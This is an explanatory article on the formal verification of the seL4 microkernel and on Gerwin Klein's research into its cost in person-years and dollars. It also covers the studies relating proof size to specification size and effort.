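# Gerwin Klein's studies of the cost and scalability of formal verification

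## What was proved about seL4, and why its cost was studied

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a computer checking the proof, that a program meets a precise specification. For decades, researchers who tried this on operating systems got no further than very simple kernels or simplified models of real ones. In 2009 a team at NICTA, a government-funded research institute in Sydney, finished such a proof for the C code of seL4, a high-performance operating system kernel. NICTA (2009) listed Gerwin Klein as leader of the verification. He is now chief scientist of Proofcraft, which maintains and extends the seL4 proofs. He and his colleagues also published what the work had cost and studied how the size of a proof depends on what it proves.

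### Specification, invariant, proof

A function that sorts a list of numbers illustrates the basic concepts. Its specification, a precise statement in logic of what the function must do, requires that the output be in ascending order, b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ, and that it contain exactly the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a function that always returns an empty list would count as correct.

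Suppose the function takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already handled. To prove that this works for lists of every length, we look for an invariant, a property that holds before and after every operation. One possible invariant is that after k insertions, the first k numbers are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the input. This is trivially true at the start, when k is 0, and each insertion preserves it. When k reaches n, the invariant is the same as the specification, so an argument of a few lines covers infinitely many lists.

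Tests cannot do that, even for tiny programs. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (2010), Klein's team gave the example of a one-line program that computes x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x=4, y=2 and one with x=8, y=16, run every part of that line and pass, but the program still divides by zero when x=0, y=−1 and when x=−1, y=0. Any competent tester would think of those cases, but nobody can be sure of thinking of every such case in a program of several thousand lines.

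Proofs about real programs are long, detailed and repetitive, and Klein warned in *Operating System Verification* that this leads people to make mistakes. Verifiers therefore use a proof assistant, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. The seL4 team used one called Isabelle. People supply the ideas, such as the invariant above, and Isabelle checks every step and fills in some of the routine ones. Only a small core of Isabelle can create theorems, so a bug outside that core cannot turn a false statement into a theorem, though it may keep a user from proving a true one.

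None of this protects against a bad specification. If the sorting specification left out the clause about the contents, Isabelle would accept a proof that the empty-list function is correct. As Klein noted, verification can show that a program meets its specification, but people have to judge whether the specification describes what they wanted, by reading and testing it.

### The layers of the seL4 proof

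A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, where no hardware protection limits the damage from a bug. In Linux or Windows, the kernel includes device drivers and file systems, so a faulty graphics driver can corrupt anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel. Its designers included only the code that has to run in privileged mode, chiefly the mechanisms that separate programs and control how they communicate, and left the rest to ordinary programs. The kernel came to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code (handwritten processor instructions). Verifying a microkernel is harder than one might expect from its size, because its parts depend heavily on one another.

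Klein's team described this kernel at three levels of detail. The most general, the abstract specification, defines what each kernel operation does but not how it does it. For example, the scheduler chooses which thread (a running strand of a program) gets the processor next. At this level, it may pick any thread that is ready to run, or an idle thread that does nothing.

The executable specification describes how the kernel does its work. For example, the scheduler searches queues of threads from the highest priority down, and threads of equal priority take turns. The team's operating system developers first wrote a prototype of the kernel in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical notation, and ran ordinary programs on it using a hardware simulator. A tool then translated the prototype into Isabelle to produce the specification, so kernel designers and proof engineers worked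 on the same design and changed it together when a proof got stuck.

The third level is the C code itself. The developers rewrote the prototype in C by hand, partly for speed and partly because Haskell programs need supporting code much larger than seL4. To reason about C, the verifiers gave a mathematical meaning to each construct in a large subset of the language and modeled memory as a function from addresses to bytes. They excluded a few constructs that kernel programmers could do without, such as "goto" jumps. The final theorem is about the C code and doesn't involve the Haskell prototype, so a mistake in the rewriting could not go unnoticed.

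Two refinement proofs connect the three levels. A refinement proof shows that a more detailed description of a system behaves only as a more abstract one allows. "Pick the ready thread with the highest priority" refines "pick any ready thread", because every choice under the stricter rule is also a choice under the looser one. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, described the method, known as forward simulation:

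1. Define a relation R between abstract states σ and detailed states s. R might hold, for example, when a linked list in memory contains the same threads as a set in the abstract specification.
2. Show that whenever R holds between σ and s, and the detailed system can step from s to s′, the abstract system can step from σ to some σ′ for which R holds between σ′ and s′ again.

When the two systems start in matching states, every run of the detailed system, however long, therefore has a matching run of the abstract one. The team showed this way that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. The model allows programs running on the kernel to change any memory they can access in any way, so the theorem holds even if those programs are buggy or malicious.

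Step 2 usually fails for arbitrary states but works for the states the kernel can reach, so the team needed invariants to describe those states. Some invariants are simple, such as the rule that no two objects overlap in memory. Others relate distant parts of the kernel. For example, before seL4 reuses a block of memory, no usable reference to the old contents may remain anywhere. Searching the whole system for references would be slow, so the kernel does a quick pointer comparison instead. This is safe only because a chain of invariants ensures that any object still in use has an entry in one particular data structure.

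The verifiers had to show that every kernel operation preserves each invariant, even operations that seem unrelated to it. By 2014 they had proved more than 150 invariants across the levels, and Klein and colleagues reported that invariants took more of the effort than the comparison between levels.

### What the theorem guarantees, and on what conditions

The team proved functional correctness, meaning that the abstract specification allows everything the C code can do. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, never writes past the end of a buffer, never follows a null pointer, and always returns from a call. Klein reports in *Correct OS kernel?* (2009) that debugging, more than six months of student projects and an automatic code scanner had found 16 bugs in the C code. Verification found another 144, in a kernel that had seemed to run fine. Most were typing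 errors or misreadings of the specification, and almost all were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole.

Klein did not claim to have proved seL4 secure. Security needs a definition of its own, which depends on what the kernel is for. And the 2009 theorem rests on assumptions about everything the team left out:

- **Compiler and linker.** The standard tools that turn C into machine code do so in agreement with the team's mathematical model of C.
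- **Hardware.** The processor behaves as its manufacturer describes, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- **Assembly code.** The handwritten instructions, which mainly handle entry to and exit from the kernel, are correct.
- **Boot code.** Some 1,200 lines of C bring the kernel into a proper initial state. Subtracting them from the 8,700 leaves the 7,500 lines that the theorem covers.

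The project's current list, *What the Proofs Assume*, also includes devices that write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so its driver needs separate verification.

Trusting the compiler was a large assumption. When the team first tried CompCert, a compiler with its own correctness proof, the verified kernel crashed because the team's linker settings relied on how the previous compiler behaved. The eventual solution was to check the compiler's output. The verifiers took the finished binary, the machine code that the processor runs, and derived its meaning from a model of the ARM processor that other researchers had tested against real chips. Automatic solvers then compared each function of the binary with the corresponding C function. With the compiler set to moderate optimisation, this worked for every function in the original proof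 except those that operate the hardware directly. Users of seL4 versions with such a binary proof need to trust the comparison tool instead of the compiler. The tool lacks the small protected core that makes Isabelle so reliable.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every unverified category, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compiler. These are the project's own findings, but they fit the pattern a sound proof should produce. The proofs have also continued to grow, and in August 2026 Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents programs from learning one another's information without authorisation.

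### Keeping the trusted part small

The theorem doesn't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel. Its practical value is that the kernel can be relied on to keep those programs apart. Andronick, Greenaway and Elphinstone, in *Towards proving security in the presence of large untrusted components*, gave the example of a game on a smartphone. The game plays no part in making reliable calls, so if the kernel isolates it from the call software, someone verifying calls can ignore it. They are left with the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for a given security property to hold.

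Their main case is a secure access controller, which Klein also used in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* (2010). This device connects a terminal to one of two networks at a time. The networks carry material of different classification, such as secret and top secret, and the designers assumed that both are hostile and work together. No information may pass between them through the device. The device needs network drivers, routing software and a web page on which the user picks a network. The designers used Linux for all of these, and each running copy has around a million lines of code, far more than anyone could verify.

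They relied on seL4's access control. A program can use a network card or a piece of memory only if it holds a capability for it, a token that names the object and the permitted operations. One copy of Linux, the router, holds capabilities for the terminal's network card and for the card of network A. When the user asks for network B, a small program called the router manager deletes the router, wipes its memory, clears the terminal's card and starts a fresh router with access to B and none to A. Only the router manager ever has access to both networks, so it is the only program on top of the kernel that the user has to trust. Klein gave its size as about 2,000 lines of C. Andronick and colleagues counted about 1,500, which together with the verified part of the kernel makes roughly 9,000 trusted lines in a system of millions.

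They also proved that the design works, using a model that marks every component that might hold data from network A. A component becomes marked when it reads from a marked component or when a marked component writes to it. The Linux copies may attempt anything their capabilities permit. The theorem, checked in Isabelle, is that no sequence of steps ever marks the card of network B.

This proof was about a model, and Klein listed the gaps between that model and the real device. Nobody had yet verified the router manager's code or proved that the simplified security model matched the kernel's specification. The device ran on an x86 version of seL4, while the kernel proof covered the ARM version. The analysis also excluded timing leaks, where one program infers something from how long another takes.

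### From feasibility to cost

Until 2009, people mostly argued about whether code-level proof of a kernel was possible at all. Klein compared its reputation to that of fusion power, always about 30 years of research away. The seL4 proof showed that it was possible for programs of around 10,000 lines, and attention moved to the cost. The access controller shows why cost matters. Its designers had to keep the trusted part small enough to verify, and that limit depends on the cost per verified line and whether it rises as programs grow.

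In his overview of operating system verification, Klein had warned that effort can grow exponentially with size, or worse. Invariants may cause a milder version of the same problem. A kernel with twice as many operations and twice as many invariants has four times as many combinations to check, although a machine can check many of them automatically.

In *An empirical research agenda for understanding formal methods productivity* (2015), Jeffery, Staples, Klein and colleagues observed that formal methods had received little rigorous empirical study and that researchers did not yet understand what drives productivity in formal methods projects. Experience from ordinary software engineering was of limited help because verification projects involve different activities and produce different things, above all proofs.

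Klein and his colleagues have used two kinds of evidence. The first is the seL4 project's record of how long people worked on each part of the proof, and on repairing it when the kernel changed. This record measures labour directly, but it comes from a single team and a single kernel. The second is a statistical analysis of how the length of many finished proofs relates to the size of the statements they prove. It has far more data points, but it counts lines of text instead of hours of work.

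## What the seL4 proofs cost in person-years and dollars

Most published figures for the cost of seL4 can be checked against one set of accounts in Klein and colleagues' 2014 paper. The unit is the person-year, the work of one person for one year.

| Work | Person-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel (design, documentation, code, testing) | 2.2 | rough estimate |
| Correctness proof, total | 20.5 | rough estimate |
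| – reusable tools and libraries | 9 | |
| – writing the specifications | 0.5 | |
| – first refinement (abstract to executable specification) | 8 | |
| – second refinement (executable specification to C) | 3 | |
| Security proofs | 4.1 | weekly count |
| Binary verification | 2 | rough estimate |

Two further pieces of work bring the total to about 31 person-years. Verifying a hand-tuned fast path for messages between programs took 0.4 person-years. Describing the kernel in terms of capabilities and proving the description's link to the abstract specification took 2 person-years.

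For the security proofs and these two items, the team went through every contributor's work week by week. It described the remaining figures, including the widely quoted ones for the correctness proof, as rough, conservative estimates. The effort for binary verification was hard to measure because two people at different institutions did it over 20 months alongside other work.

Proving invariants took about 6.4 person-years, which was 80% of the effort in the first refinement and nearly three times the effort of building the kernel. The second refinement took much less effort because the executable specification was already close to C and the verifiers did not have to prove any invariants about the C code.

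The security proofs took less effort because the verifiers could work on the abstract specification and rely on the refinement proofs to show that the results also held for the code. Integrity, the property that programs cannot change data without authorisation, took 7.4 person-months to prove. The team estimated that a proof directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long.

The confidentiality work took 40.7 person-months, only half of which went into the confidentiality proofs themselves. The abstract specification left some choices open, such as which ready thread runs next. A kernel could meet the specification and still leak a secret by making one of these choices depend on it. The verifiers spent 18.5 person-months removing the open choices and repairing the existing proofs. Changing the scheduler took another 1.8 person-months.

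### Why sources quote 11, 12, 20 or 25 person-years

The 11 person-years cover only the two refinements. Adding the 9 person-years for reusable tools gives 20, or 20.5 with the specifications. Klein wrote in 2010 that the kernel verification itself took about 12 person-years, and NICTA used the same number in its 2009 slides. That figure may be the 11 plus the half year for specifications, rounded up.

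Klein described the 25 person-years as the effort spent on verification, including exploratory work and models that the team later dropped. According to *Proof Statistics*, a web page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the figure also covers the design and implementation of the kernel. NICTA's breakdown supports this broader description, since it includes two person-years of kernel design in the 25. The corresponding total in the 2014 accounts is 22.7 person-years (2.2 for the kernel and 20.5 for the proof), and the abandoned work might explain the difference.

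A 2012 article said that developing a system the way seL4 was developed costs around 25 times as much as developing one without verification, testing or quality assurance. On the seL4 mailing list, Toby Murray (2015), one of the verifiers, said he could see how someone might arrive at that ratio. The figure then in circulation for seL4 was 25 person-years, and he recalled an old estimate of about one person-year for writing a simple teaching kernel. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authoritative source.

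### From person-years to dollars

In 2010 Klein put the cost at about $700 per line of code for all 25 person-years of work, and at under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel proof. In 2014 Klein and colleagues gave $362 per SLOC (source line of code, not counting blank lines and comments) for 22.7 person-years, so the cost appears to have halved.

To see what changed, we can work out the price of a person-year that each figure implies, by multiplying the cost per line by the number of lines and dividing by the person-years. With 8,700 lines, the results are:

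| Figure | Person-years | Dollars per line | Implied dollars per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, whole project | 25 | 700 | 244,000 |
| 2010, kernel proof only | 12 | under 350 | under 254,000 |
| 2010, projected repeat | 8 to 10 | 230 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| 2014, kernel and correctness proof | 22.7 | 362 | 139,000 |
| 2014, projected repeat | 8 | 127 | 138,000 |
| 2014, security proofs | 4.1 | 78 | 166,000 |

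Between the two papers, the effort fell by 9% and the price of a person-year by 43%. At the 2010 price, the 2014 total would be about $636 per line. Most of the apparent saving therefore comes from a change in accounting, perhaps in overheads or exchange rates, so the two papers' dollar figures are not directly comparable.

The line count cannot explain the gap. NICTA's slides give the project's cost as $6 million, which matches $700 per line for 8,700 lines. The kernel would have needed more than 15,000 lines to reach the 2010 cost with the 2014 figures, but Klein and colleagues described it as on the order of 10,000.

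Later accounts by team members are imprecise about what the $362 per line covers. *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a paper by the defence contractor General Dynamics and NICTA with Klein among its authors, calls it the cost of the correctness proof, although it also includes building the kernel. Gernot Heiser, a co-author of the 2014 accounts, wrote in a 2016 blog post, *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff*, that seL4 had cost less than $400 per line, excluding one-off investments in tools. But the $362 includes the 9 person-years spent on tools and libraries, and without them the cost is about $218 per line at the 2014 price.

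### What a second kernel would cost

The team expected a repeat to be much cheaper. In 2010, Klein estimated 10, maybe 8, person-years for a similar amount of code if the same people did the work with the tools they had by then. In 2014, Klein and colleagues projected 6 person-years for the proof of a new kernel and 8 including the kernel itself, or $127 per line. That same year, Potts and colleagues thought a similar effort would cost half as much as the first, around $200 per line. Their starting figure was higher because it included the $78 for the security proofs.

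Reusing the tools accounts for only part of the projected saving. The two seL4 refinements took 11 person-years, excluding the work of building the tools, so a proof in 6 person-years would also require experience to cut that effort by almost half. That is plausible for people who have just spent years learning to do such proofs, but less so for a new team.

Heiser's blog post also reports that his group verified two operations of BilbyFS, a file system for flash memory, at 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. BilbyFS was written in Cogent, a language whose compiler generates C code and a proof that the C is correct. Heiser warned against reading too much into the comparison because the verified pieces were small. BilbyFS is also more modular than a microkernel, which explains part of the saving.

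### The comparison with certified systems

seL4 looks cheapest next to software certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. Its assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. The team repeatedly cited a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6. Even EAL7 doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code, which seL4 has, so the team argued that it had delivered more assurance for less money.

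An error at first inflated seL4's cost advantage. The team's 2009 conference paper gave the rule of thumb as $10,000 per line, which Klein and colleagues later called "an embarrassing typo". NICTA also used the wrong figure in its slides that year, which compared $6 million for seL4 with $87 million for an EAL6 certification, a ratio of more than 14. At the correct $1,000 per line, EAL6 would cost $8.7 million, about 1.5 times as much as seL4. With the lower cost per person-year in the 2014 accounts, the ratio is about 2.8.

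Klein's source for the $1,000 figure was Hart's *SDR Security Threats in an Open Source World* (2004). Hart worked for Green Hills Software, which sells the INTEGRITY operating system, and argued in the paper that military radios should not run on Linux, a competing product. According to Hart, Green Hills had validated INTEGRITY to the highest levels of a flight safety standard and was having it certified to EAL6 or EAL7. Hart wrote that the costs of "such validations" approach $1,000 per line. The paper doesn't break down this figure or separate the cost of the safety work from that of the security work.

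Hart also wrote before anyone could know the final cost. *Integrity at EAL6+* (Ganssle, 2008) reported that INTEGRITY received its EAL6+ certificate in 2008 after three years in the certification process, which therefore began around 2005. The security part of Hart's figure must have been at least partly a vendor's forecast about its own product.

It is also unclear what the $1,000 covers. Hart mentioned only validation. Potts and colleagues took the figure to include design, implementation and certification, as did Heiser (2021) in *Verification and seL4*, a university lecture. On their reading, the certified product's cost includes items that seL4's does not. According to Ganssle, the US National Security Agency spent two years trying to break into INTEGRITY. The seL4 figures include no outside evaluation.

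Klein conceded in 2010 that comparing the seL4 proof with Common Criteria evaluations "is not entirely fair", because the evaluations are mostly about security properties, while the proof was about functional correctness, and because verification is only one part of certification. He argued that proving functional correctness is generally no easier than proving one particular security property, and that verification costs more than any other part of certification. Both arguments are reasonable, but he gave no figures for either.

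The seL4 proof probably cost no more per line than conventional work at the highest assurance levels, and it tied the code more closely to its specification. A precise ratio would require published accounts for a second certified system, but there are few candidates. Ganssle counted only two or three other software products at EAL6, and Heiser's lecture notes say that the National Security Agency later stopped certifying at EAL5 and above.

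### Twice or five times the cost of ordinary software

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that repeating seL4 would take only twice the effort of a traditionally engineered system with no assurance. In 2017, Klein, Andronick and colleagues wrote in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verification was about five times as expensive as good-quality traditional engineering. They cited the same passage of the 2014 paper, which does not contain a factor of five.

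The factor of two comes from dividing the 8 person-years for a repeat by 4 person-years for an ordinary kernel. The 4 is itself an estimate, from a program called SLOCCount that predicts effort from the number of lines. For the factor of five, several pairs of figures come close:

| Verified system | Ordinary system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Projected repeat with kernel, 8 | SLOCCount estimate, 4 | 2.0 |
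| Refinement proofs only, 11 | Actual work on the seL4 kernel, 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Whole correctness proof, 20.5 | SLOCCount estimate, 4 | 5.1 |
| Kernel and correctness proof, 22.7 | SLOCCount estimate, 4 | 5.7 |
| Kernel and correctness proof, 22.7 | Actual work on the seL4 kernel, 2.2 | 10.3 |
| Kernel and proof without reusable tools, 13.7 | Pistachio kernel, 6 | 2.3 |

The two claims are compatible because the figure of two is a forecast for an experienced team with its tools in place, while the figure of five is roughly what the first attempt cost.

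Pistachio, in the last row, is a similar microkernel that a team in Karlsruhe built in about 6 person-years, drawing on its experience with an earlier microkernel. It is the only ordinary kernel here with its own reported effort. Heiser wrote in his blog post that seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, which is close to the ratio in the table. The slides *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019) give a ratio of four, with seL4 at $400 per line and Pistachio at $100.

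The ratio of verification cost to development cost depends as much on the development figure as on the proof effort. The 2.2 person-years spent on the seL4 kernel produced code in which the verifiers then found 144 bugs, so an ordinary team would have had to spend more to get a finished product. Heiser made a similar point about Pistachio, whose figure excludes the later work of finding bugs. But the seL4 kernel took much less effort than SLOCCount predicted. If the tool generally overestimates the effort for kernels of this kind, a ratio based on its estimate makes verification look cheaper than it is.

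### The cost of changing a verified kernel

All these figures are for a kernel that does not change. Whenever the developers change seL4, an automated run of all the proofs shows which parts fail, and someone has to repair them. Klein and colleagues said they could not quantify the cost of these repairs in general, but they described several cases.

Small optimisations that don't alter the kernel's visible behaviour took little effort to verify. If one took a day to write, one person could typically verify it in two or three days. The developers also added a system call (a request that a program makes to the kernel) that combines a short sequence of existing calls. Designing and implementing it took a day, and adjusting the proof took less than 0.25 person-months.

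The team made a much larger change when it moved from its first, simplified kernel to the full one, with interrupts, ARM page tables and separate address spaces. It modified about 12% of the existing Haskell code and added another 37%. Design and implementation took several person-months, and re-verification took 1.5 to 2 person-years, about 32% of the time spent on verification up to then. The existing invariants needed only minor adjustments, but the new code brought many new ones, which the verifiers also had to prove for the old operations.

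Adding reply capabilities took more work for its size than any other change. A reply capability is a token that the kernel creates when one program calls another. It lets the receiver send back one answer, and the kernel then deletes it. The developers added this feature after the first refinement was complete. It made up less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Until then, the kernel had created and deleted capabilities only under controlled conditions, and many invariants relied on that. Now it did so during ordinary message passing. Some of the conditions that the proof needed did not hold there, so the verifiers had to write special-case proofs or change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

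This change took about five times as much effort as the move to the full kernel, relative to the amount of code it touched. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor guide to the effort of repairing a proof, at least when a change cuts across old invariants. Both changes were made while the proof was still growing. The percentages imply that the team had by then spent about 5 or 6 of the eventual 11 person-years on verification.

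Verification also saves some work, which partly offsets this cost. Klein and colleagues pointed out that verified code no longer needs fixes for implementation bugs, which are otherwise a common kind of change. Invariants can also make a change simpler. In one case, the verifiers' knowledge from the proof let the developers shrink an optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### New processors and the real-time kernel

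The proofs have since moved to other processors. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, dates the first proofs for x86 to 2018 and for RISC-V, an open processor design, to 2020. On 64-bit Arm, Proofcraft completed functional correctness in April 2024, integrity in April 2025 and confidentiality in August 2026. The same sequence on the original 32-bit Arm ran from 2009 to 2013, so the time from first proof to last fell from about four years to a little over two.

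Proofcraft's announcements give dates but no person-years, and calendar time is a poor measure of effort because it includes time spent waiting for funding. In slides from 2022, for example, Proofcraft reported that it had funding for the invariants of the 64-bit Arm proof but not yet for its two refinements.

In June 2026 Proofcraft also finished the functional correctness proof of the MCS version of seL4 for RISC-V. MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which critical and less critical programs share a processor, as in a car. In this version, the kernel allocates and controls processor time as a resource. Proofcraft calls it the largest new feature of seL4, with wide-ranging changes to the code and the interface. It is therefore an extreme case of the cross-cutting changes that were expensive in the original project.

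The work took years and considerable effort, according to Proofcraft. By 2022 there was funding only to start the proof linking the design to the C code. The seL4 Foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* reports that a donation later paid for the framework of that proof, which covers about 500 C functions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, is now funding Proofcraft to port the finished proof to 64-bit Arm.

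## How proof size relates to specification size and effort

The seL4 accounts record the cost of finished work, but a manager pricing the verification of a new system needs an estimate based on something that exists early in the project. Between 2013 and 2015, Klein and his colleagues at NICTA looked for such an indicator in the seL4 files. They compared specification size with code size, proof size with effort, and the size of individual statements with the length of their proofs.

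### Specifications and code

In *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing* (2013), Staples, Kolanski and colleagues counted the lines that handle each system call in the C code, the abstract specification and the executable specification. The correlation coefficient, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, was 0.89 between the two specifications, 0.92 between the abstract specification and the C code, and 0.95 between the executable specification and the C code.

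Klein and his colleagues also tried function points, a standard measure of software size based on what users require. seL4 had no requirements document, so they worked from the user manual. Function points correlated only weakly with the size of the C code (0.19), the executable specification (0.15) and the abstract specification (0.31), and none of these correlations was statistically significant.

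In 2017, Klein and colleagues described the strong relationships as linear, but for two of the three they reported the coefficient as rho, the usual symbol for a rank correlation. A high rank correlation shows that longer specifications go with longer code, but not that the relationship is linear. The data points also overlap, because system calls share code and each extract includes the shared parts.

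If specifications grow with code, a large system will have a large specification, and it will be harder to judge whether that specification describes what people want. Klein and colleagues addressed this by proving higher-level properties of the specification, such as integrity, which have much shorter descriptions.

### Proof length and effort

Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, compared lines of Isabelle text with person-weeks of work for nine parts of the seL4 project, six proofs and three specifications. A straight line fitted the data with an R² of 0.914, where R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line or curve accounts for and 1 is a perfect fit. For 24 individual contributions, they compared the effort people reported with all the lines they had changed, and got an R² of 0.93. The two fitted lines had quite different slopes, which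 is unsurprising because the second count includes text that someone later rewrote.

With only nine points, one or two large proofs can dominate the fit. Combining the effort reported in the 2014 accounts with line counts from *Automation for Proof Engineering* (2018), the doctoral thesis of group member Daniel Matichuk, allows a rough cross-check.

| Proof | Lines | Person-years | Lines per person-year |
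|---|---|---|---|
| First refinement, including invariants | 100,070 | 8 | 12,500 |
| Integrity | 8,116 | 0.62 | 13,100 |
| Confidentiality, without the changes to the specification | 19,579 | 1.7 | 11,500 |

The rates are close, even though the first proof is 12 times as long as the second. This is partly luck, because the line counts come from a later version of the proofs and the figure of 8 person-years is a rough estimate. The second refinement probably went faster. Gernot Heiser's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) gives 165,000 handwritten lines for the 11 person-years of both refinements, or 15,000 lines per person-year.

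Within this project, the length of a proof was a good guide to the effort it took. These rates are for proofs people wrote by hand and don't apply to proofs written by AI.

### Statements and their proofs

The largest study was about lemmas, the intermediate statements proved on the way to a larger theorem. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015), Matichuk, Murray and colleagues analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 proofs and from two projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online library of Isabelle proofs. The two projects were JinjaThreads, which is about a Java-like programming language, and SATSolverVerification, which is about programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true.

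They measured a statement by the number of different definitions needed to write it, including the definitions that those definitions use, all the way down. In an example from the thesis, A and B are large concepts with sizes of 100 and 200:

- C means "not A, or not B". Its size is 303: 100 for A, 200 for B, one each for "not" and "or", and one for C itself.
- E means "either B or C, but not both". Its size is 305, since it adds only itself and the exclusive "or". B doesn't count a second time.
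- The lemma "if E, then A or not B" adds the "if … then", which makes 306.

The size of a lemma's proof is the number of lines needed to state and prove that lemma and all the lemmas it relies on within the same project. A lemma that follows in one line from a theorem with a long proof therefore also counts as having a long proof.

This "raw" measure overstates the size of some lemmas. For example, "C or not C" has a raw size of 305 but is true whatever C means. Matichuk and colleagues therefore also used an "idealised" size, which leaves out definitions the proof never uses. For "C or not C", only "or" and "not" remain, so the idealised size is 2.

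For each project, they fitted a quadratic curve, with proof size equal to as² + bs + c for a statement of size s. The thesis gives these results:

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw | R², idealised | Idealised size of main theorem | Lines of proof for main theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.845 | 0.937 | 949 | 32,214 |
| seL4 first refinement | 4,143 | 0.724 | 0.799 | 1,746 | 67,856 |
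| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.735 | 0.889 | 1,083 | 8,116 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.154 | 0.730 | 1,323 | 19,579 |
| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 0.457 | 0.694 | 453 | 39,821 |
| SATSolverVerification | 481 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 57 | 21,788 |

(The introduction to the thesis chapter gives 0.73 as the lowest idealised value, but the correct figure is 0.694, for JinjaThreads.)

The confidentiality proofs show why the raw measure can fail. They contain a cluster of lemmas that have a raw size of about 2,000 because they mention the whole abstract specification. Yet these lemmas state general facts and have very short proofs. Because of them, the raw curve bends slightly downwards. With the idealised measure, it bends upwards, as in the other projects.

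Matichuk also tried straight lines and exponential curves, which fitted much worse, and a cubic term, which improved the fit only marginally. He explains the quadratic relationship by generalising the problem with invariants and kernel operations. In his account, verifying n properties of k lines of code takes on the order of n × k lines of proof, so the proof grows with the square of the program's size if n and k increase in proportion. The seL4 verifiers had already suspected quadratic growth.

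The fits are less impressive than the number of lemmas suggests. Sizes are cumulative, so the proof of a late theorem includes the proofs of most of the lemmas before it. The 15,018 data points therefore overlap heavily and contain much less information than as many independent measurements would.

### Can anyone know the idealised size in advance?

The aim was to predict the size of a proof before anyone writes it. The raw specification size can be measured once the definitions exist, but the idealised size depends on which definitions the finished proof uses. Matichuk accepts that the idealised size can't be used for early prediction and presents it as a way to explain existing proofs.

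Klein and colleagues argued that a proof engineer could approximate the idealised size by first removing obviously unrelated definitions. That would probably work for the confidentiality lemmas, where a general fact refers to the entire kernel. The argument is less convincing for the invariants, where almost every lemma included definitions that its proof didn't need. According to Matichuk, this became clear only after the idealised analysis, although the group had worked with these proofs for years.

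Idealised size is also a somewhat circular measure. A long proof tends to use more definitions than a short one, so fewer are excluded from its idealised size. This alone would produce some correlation between idealised size and proof length. The raw results are therefore better evidence of how well specification size predicts proof length. The raw correlation is reasonably strong in four of the six projects, with R² between 0.72 and 0.85, and weak in the other two.

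### A check on the whole archive

Later in 2015, in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues applied the same measures to all 215 entries then in the archive. With the idealised measure, R² was above 0.7 for 50 entries and between 0.5 and 0.7 for another 50. The rest had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas for a fit. Most of the best fits were for software verification projects, so the pattern seems specific to that kind of proof.

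One of the failures is Psi_Calculi, which formalises a family of languages. Nearly every lemma in it mentions the same very large definition, so most statements have about the same size, and size cannot distinguish the short proofs from the long ones.

This check was not fully independent, since Matichuk was one of its four authors. Two of the three projects they named as examples of a good fit, JinjaThreads and SATSolverVerification, had been in the original sample.

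Even among the best fits, the steepness of the curve, *a*, ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. The predicted proofs for two statements of the same size in different projects could therefore differ in length by a factor of 300. Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone cannot predict proof size, though it could be part of a better measure.

### The gap between lemmas and whole projects

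Together, the results suggest that effort grows with the square of specification size, because proof size grows with the square of specification size and effort grows in proportion to proof size. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the results "seem to (transitively) indicate" this. Matichuk is less cautious, and in the thesis abstract presents quadratic growth of effort as something the analysis demonstrates. In the chapter, Matichuk extrapolates that verifying 100,000 lines of code would probably take tens of millions of lines of proof.

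Klein and colleagues acknowledged a gap between their studies. The 2013 study counted lines of specification for each system call, the 2014 study counted lines of proof for whole projects, and the 2015 study counted definitions in single lemmas. Nobody had shown that the number of definitions in a lemma corresponds to the length of a specification. A direct test would require data on the effort spent verifying each system call, and the seL4 records are not detailed enough.

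A curve fitted to the lemmas of one project may not describe the differences between projects, as the main theorems in the table also show. SATSolverVerification needed more lines of proof for its main theorem than the seL4 confidentiality proof did, although its theorem involves 57 definitions and the confidentiality theorem involves 1,323. The curve for the seL4 invariants would predict about 46,000 lines for the integrity theorem, nearly six times the actual number. This is partly because the integrity proof builds on the invariants, whose proof the measure does not count.

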